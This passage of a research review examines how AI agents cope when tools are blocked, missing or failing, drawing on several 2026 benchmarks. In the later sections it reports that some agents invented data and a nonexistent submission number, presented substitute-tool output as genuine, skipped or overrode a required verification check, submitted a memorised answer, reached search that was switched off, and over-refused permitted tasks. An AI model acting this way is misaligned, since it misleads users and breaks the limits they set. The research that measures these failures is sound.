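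Xu and colleagues designed VISTA, the system they were testing, and reproduced most of the rival methods themselves. Claude Code, which they ran as released except for its task tools, solved 32 of the 75 tasks. It processed far more tokens than VISTA, but 93% of its input came from the provider's cache, so it cost only slightly more ($1.05 per task against $0.93). A harness that often rewrites its history saves tokens but loses some of the discount for repeated text. Fan and colleagues list a single price for input tokens, so their reported savings could differ under cached prices.

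### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

An agent can lose parts of its history that neither a file nor a search can restore. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the AI benchmark nonprofit ARC Prize, reports the results of running one model in two harnesses in September 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so an agent that forgets what it has learned and explores again loses points even if it finishes the game.

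Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness called the Provider Adapter. They differ in several ways:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A minimal one shared by all providers | Context features designed by the model's provider |
| Private reasoning | Not kept between requests | Kept between requests |
| Long histories | The model carries forward visible notes of its choice | The provider's compaction feature condenses the conversation |

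Code tools probably do not explain the gap, because ARC Prize's policy is to test without them unless the published configuration includes them. However, the two best scores come from different reasoning settings, with Astra scoring 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The next table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap, points |
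|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In the standard harness, Astra kept 64% of its score at maximum effort but only 18% at low effort. Except in the last row, more reasoning narrowed the gap, which makes sense if the agent had to work out the game again before each action. The restriction also raised costs at every setting. At maximum effort, the standard harness cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for the Provider Adapter.

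### Whether context explains the whole gap

OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model and explained how it might arise. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

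OpenAI reran the 25 public games with reasoning kept and compaction on. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% under the official harness to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol had therefore kept 35% of its score under the official harness. Astra kept a larger share of its score at maximum effort but lost more points. ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, unpublished set of games, so the two results do not show whether the stronger model depends less on its history.

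Both of OpenAI's settings affect what the model can see from earlier steps, so lost context is the most plausible main cause of the gap. But neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports a score with only one of the settings turned on, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from lost reasoning and how much from poorly managed history. At least three other things may also have contributed.

OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning left in the conversation, so a harness that removes it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Some of the loss could come from that mismatch, as with the smallest Nemotron model's calls to missing tools. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose less in the same harness.

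The programming interface may also matter. OpenAI used its newer Responses API and advises developers not to use its older one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so chance could account for part of the gap at any one setting. Chance is unlikely to account for much of it, because the Provider Adapter was ahead by at least 35 points at all six settings.

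The 61.5-point gap with no reasoning effort is hard to explain by lost reasoning alone. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the standard harness had none to discard, so compaction or some other difference would have to be responsible. In the standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. It may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize does not report whether it did.

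A cleaner test would run Astra through the same interface four times, once for each combination of retained reasoning and compaction switched on or off. Comparing the scores would show what each setting contributes and whether one matters less when the other is on.

ARC Prize and OpenAI also disagree about which harness gives the more useful score. ARC Prize wants an interface that treats every provider alike and expects a truly general system to succeed with it. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. He acknowledges that using different settings for each provider makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

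Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a model's progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. The same problem affects later scores, because ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 by November 2026 without labelling the harness. The list gives GPT-6 99.95%, close to Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores may also depend on the providers' own context management.

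## How agents respond when tools are blocked or missing

Success rates reveal how much an agent lost, but very little about what it did after a tool failed. Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's booking and its usual cancellation tool stops working. It can respond in four ways:

- It can use a permitted substitute, such as another tool that cancels bookings. Agents on the cyber benchmarks did this when they lost bash and ran shell commands through Python.
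- It can plan a longer route, such as finding the customer's account, then the booking's internal number, then a tool that accepts that number.
- It can stop and tell the user what is missing.
- It can go beyond its permissions, for example by skipping a check that the user required.

Only the first two responses are recovery within the rules. Stopping is correct only when there is no permitted way to complete the task, so an experimenter has to know which tasks remain solvable after the restriction.

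### A simulated shop with 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks that an agent can solve only by chaining tools together. Each tool takes certain kinds of information and returns others. For example, one might take the names of a product and a store and return whether the product is in stock. The agent never receives the full list of tools. It searches for them by describing the information it has or needs, and each search returns up to 30 matches. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine different tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

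The benchmark's software can block tools that lie on valid routes. When the agent's search would have returned a blocked tool, the software returns a replacement instead. If the blocked tool looks up the refund status of an order, the replacement can behave in three ways:

- An explicit failure returns an error message, such as a notice that the service is unavailable.
- A silent failure returns a wrong value without any warning. In the researchers' example, the refund status is "tuna".
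- A misleading tool does something related, such as returning the order's status instead of the refund's.

The severity of the blocking depends on how many routes it closes:

Block ratio = valid routes closed ÷ valid routes at the start

Liu and colleagues blocked tools to close 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each task's valid routes, then tested a condition with only one route left. At least one route always stayed open, and every model faced the same blocked tools. All four models in this test did worse as more routes were closed. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked and about 30% with one route left, which is a little under 60% of its original success rate.

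### Why silent failures did most harm

The researchers compared the three kinds of failure by blocking the same tools each time and changing only how the replacements behaved. Every model they tested had its lowest success rate with silent failures.

The agents' next steps suggest why. After an explicit failure, no agent used the error message as an input to a later call. After a silent failure, agents passed the false value into a later call in 42.2% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9% and Llama 3.3 70B in 75.5%. Without an error message to identify the failed step, an agent can continue with an approach that can't work. When something later goes wrong, it has to work out which earlier result to distrust.

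Misleading tools caused little trouble in a test that mixed all three kinds of replacement tools. They made up at most 3% of the replacements that any model called, probably because their names and descriptions made them easy to recognize. Explicit errors did cause some problems, because agents sometimes kept searching for tools that could use the result the failed call should have returned.

In most of the coding and cyber experiments, the removal of a tool was visible to the agent, because the tool was absent from its list or calling it produced an error. These results may therefore understate the harm from a tool that keeps running but returns bad data.

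### When only the longest route is left

In the hardest test, Liu and colleagues again left one route open, but chose the longest valid one. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from about 30% under ordinary blocking to just over 10%, which is about 22% of its unrestricted rate. Ordinary blocking also left a single route, so the further drop came from which route was left open.

A longer route is harder because the agent has to discover it and then make more calls without a mistake. Even with nothing blocked, success rates tended to fall as the shortest solution grew longer, so some of the loss would probably occur without any failed tools. The researchers could separate these two causes by giving agents a library in which the long route had always been the only one and no replacement tools interfered.

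Liu and colleagues write that the longest-route test hit stronger models especially hard. Stronger models did lose more percentage points, but they also had more to lose. GPT-5.4 was also not the strongest model on the benchmark, since with nothing blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.1%. The test shows that a model can solve half the tasks under normal conditions and still replan poorly, but it doesn't establish that greater strength makes replanning worse.

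The agents had much more trouble choosing tools than finding them. In failed runs with blocking, they had already found a tool that would have helped before 71.1% of their unproductive calls. They tended to use whatever they had found most recently, but the useful tool had often turned up several searches earlier. Most models gained less than 5 points even when the researchers told them to keep exploring, up to five times, if they tried to finish with a wrong answer.

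Failed runs ended differently from model to model, and blocking hardly changed the pattern. The table shows each model's most common ending as a share of the failures the researchers analysed.

| Model | Most common ending | Nothing blocked | Tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | States that it cannot find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
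| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Searches until the run ends | 90.8% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave up on solvable tasks even though it was told that every task had a solution. Giving up is better for the user than making up an answer, but the model still failed to recover.

### An earlier test with a guaranteed second route

A year earlier, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested recovery on shorter tasks in *Hell or High Water*. They took a collection of questions paired with database queries and kept the questions whose query contains another query. An agent can answer such a question with one function that runs the whole query, or with several functions that run its parts in turn. The resulting test has 830 questions and 4,450 functions, with at least two separate ways to reach each answer.

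The software disabled the first function each agent tried to use to solve the question, so every agent met a failure on the route it had chosen. *PlanBench-XL* instead sets its blocked tools in advance, which means an agent may happen to start on an unblocked route and never need to recover.

All the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse when functions failed. Larger models answered more questions overall but still lost accuracy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that model size gives only weak protection. The models also had more trouble finding backup plans as the number of irrelevant functions grew. When the researchers disabled every solution, some models detected that none was left, while others used up all their turns.

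The number of calls in the backup plan affected how hard a question was in PlanBench-XL, but not in the earlier benchmark. The two findings are compatible because no question in the earlier benchmark needed more than three steps, and length may start to matter only on longer routes.

### Coding agents under a security policy

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how coding agents cope with the kinds of restrictions that companies place on their computers. They ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, at three levels of security:

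- At the open level, the agent has full administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a disk it can write to anywhere.
- At the middle level, it loses only its administrator rights.
- At the strict level, it can also reach only 205 approved internet domains and write to only a few folders, and the system blocks every way of regaining administrator rights.

The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent learns of them only when a command returns an error. An attempt to do something forbidden is therefore not evidence of rule-breaking in this study.

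The researchers checked which tasks an agent could still solve at the strict level while obeying the policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but they wrote a different solution for each that obeyed the policy. The other seven were impossible, for example because the task required installing a program in a protected folder. The next table covers the 82 solvable tasks.

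| Model | Open | Strict | Drop, points | Retained share | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 79.3% | 3.2 | 96% | +24% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 2.4 | 97% | +68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6% | 73.6% | 4.0 | 95% | +11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 67.5% | 9.7 | 87% | +24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8% | 70.7% | 6.1 | 92% | +36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.2% | 60.2% | 13.0 | 82% | +8% |
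| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 68.7% | 4.1 | 94% | +21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 58.9% | 13.5 | 81% | +20% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 58.9% | 12.2 | 83% | +20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 57.3% | 12.2 | 82% | +9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10.9 | 81% | +5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 55.7% | 43.9% | 11.8 | 79% | +25% |

Stronger models generally lost less. The five with the highest open scores kept 87% to 97% of their success rate, and of the other seven, only Opus 4.8 kept more than 83%. OpenAI's three models are the most directly comparable because they all ran in Codex. From strongest to weakest, Sol kept 96%, Terra 87% and Luna 82%.

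Davidovich and colleagues warn against treating these differences as a ranking, since they ran each task only three times. The size of the loss also depends on the harness. On all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its own harness and 13.9 in Codex. Fable 5's results partly reflect Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to that model. Accomplish AI paid for the study and employs all its authors.

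The contrast with GPT-5.4's collapse in PlanBench-XL probably comes from the options the agents had left. With a shell, a strong model can compile a missing program from its source code or fetch the same package from an approved site. In PlanBench-XL's retail tasks, the model's only option was to find the one remaining chain of tool calls.

### What the workarounds cost

Losing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. The 12 models' average success rate on solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 66.9% at the middle level and to 65.1% at the strict level. Almost all the extra failures were runs that reached the time limit or finished with a wrong solution. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Some agents might have recovered with more time, as a generous token limit seems to have let agents do on the cyber benchmarks.

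The loss was concentrated in the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it barely moved. These figures allow a rough estimate of the recovered share, which again requires an assumption about the score with no workaround, as it did for Cursor's sealed coding tasks. If agents without a workaround would have failed all 32 tasks, then:

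Recovered share = 54.5 ÷ 70.3 ≈ 78%

This is probably too high, because some agents never ran into the policy. In the runs with complete logs, 51.6% hit at least one block, and 46.7% of those still passed. The other 48.4% hit none, and 66.2% of those passed. If only the runs that hit a block needed a workaround, agents without one would have scored 0.484 × 66.2 ≈ 32%, and the actual score in these runs was about 56%:

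Recovered share = (56 − 32) ÷ (70.3 − 32) ≈ 63%

The second estimate may be too low because it counts an agent that avoided a forbidden action from the start as needing no workaround. It could also be too high because some blocked actions, such as installing an optional package, were irrelevant to the solution. Either way, agents seem to have recovered well over half of the expected loss.

Grading can also hide an agent's recovery. One task asked for a working copy of the database program SQLite. Many agents built it in a folder where they could write, but the original grader checked only the folders where an administrator would usually install it, and failed every run. After Davidovich and colleagues made the grader check the folder named in the task, 80.6% of the runs passed. The per-model table appears to use the original graders, which would explain why its strict scores average about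 a point lower than the study's overall figure.

To find out what caused the extra cost, the team ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, at both the open and strict levels. The median cost of both tasks roughly tripled at the strict level. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task, compiling a verified compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, training an image classifier. The researchers attribute 97% of the extra cost to building workarounds, such as assembling a set of development tools from source. The results suggest that an agent can spend as much on a workaround that fails as on one that succeeds. The cost increases on these two tasks were unusually large, since Luna's cost over all the solvable tasks rose by only 9%.

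Agents can spend a lot of money if they don't stop when a task is impossible. The cost of attempting all seven impossible tasks once rose from $1.28 at the open level to $47.85 at the strict level for Grok 4.5, and from $3.94 to $7.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from subtracting the two sets of totals in the study. About 60% of Grok's extra spending went on tasks that no agent could have completed within the policy.

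One of those seven tasks still had 13 passes. The agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens, but the policy blocked the download. In one log the researchers describe, the agent never obtained or counted the data, yet it submitted exactly the expected number. It may have remembered the answer from its training data. Someone looking only at the success rate would mistake this for a workaround.

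### Disclosing a missing tool or hiding the gap

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems for work such as travel booking, banking and file management. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask the user instead.

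Two of the eight kinds of change involve tools. In one, the researchers removed a required tool before the run, and in the other, they made it fail during the run. For some of the 17 models, the table shows how often the model stopped, counting only pairs in which it succeeded when it should have acted.

| Model | Stopped when a tool was missing | Stopped when a tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60.3% |
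| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 81.0% |

Each kind of change has fewer than 40 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences suggest that noticing a tool is missing from the list and giving up after an error are separate abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro always stopped when a tool was missing from the list but often carried on after an error, while the OpenAI models did the reverse.

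In transcripts from a disaster-relief task, the user required the agent to check available supplies before making any request, but the tool for checking them was missing. Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and gave the user three options. GPT-5.5 also reported that the tool was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools at all, invented quantities of water and medical kits, and reported a submission number that did not exist.

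In another task, the agent had to read a student's financial-aid application, but the researchers had removed the tool for reading it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and presented the results as if they had come from the application. Gemini 3 Flash also stated when the student would receive the money, which the substitute tool it used could not have shown. Five other models declined to use a substitute.

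A third agent had no tool for counting words. It told the user this but carried out the later steps anyway. An agent that reports a missing tool may therefore still continue when it should stop, and a grader that reads only the final message could wrongly conclude that the agent had correctly stopped.

A rule against unapproved tool substitutes can make agents stop more often, but it can also keep them from recovering in ways that are permitted. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check every request and never replace a required tool with another. The share of task pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash got both versions right rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. The share for Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it also began to stop on tasks it should have completed. Its success rate on those tasks dropped by nearly 20 points.

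### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent's workaround for a failed tool can break the user's instructions. In one task from the same study, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless the traveller was verified, and the researchers made the verification tool fail. Of the seven models whose behaviour they describe, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cancelled despite receiving errors, while Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check.

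Opus 4.7 read the customer's account, decided that this was enough verification, and cancelled the trip. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the model served the purpose of the check without using the required tool. One could argue that the instruction required verification but left the method open. A benchmark that scored only whether the agent cancelled the trip would have counted all five cases as successful recoveries.

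Sometimes a restriction fails to block the tool. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested agents on puzzle games, mazes and terminal tasks with web search switched off in the configuration. The search tool was still reachable, and an audit of the logs found that agents had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs (0.18%). This is weak evidence about agents' willingness to break rules, since switching search off in the configuration is not the same as telling an agent not to search.

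Rodionov excluded all five affected rounds of testing, whether or not the searches had succeeded, and later closed the gap that had allowed them. The low rate cannot be generalized to other settings because many of these runs were games and mazes, where a web search helps little. On public coding benchmarks, some agents looked up the fix in most of their attempts.

In 2026, AI developers also disclosed incidents in which agents under test reached systems they were not authorised to use. These incidents cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate, which is the share of runs where an agent meets a restriction and still finishes the task by permitted means. Incident reports cover only runs that went wrong and that somebody noticed, so they leave out comparable runs in which the agent stopped or found a permitted route. Even a complete count of unauthorised access would measure how often agents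 broke their limits, not how much of their performance they could recover within them.
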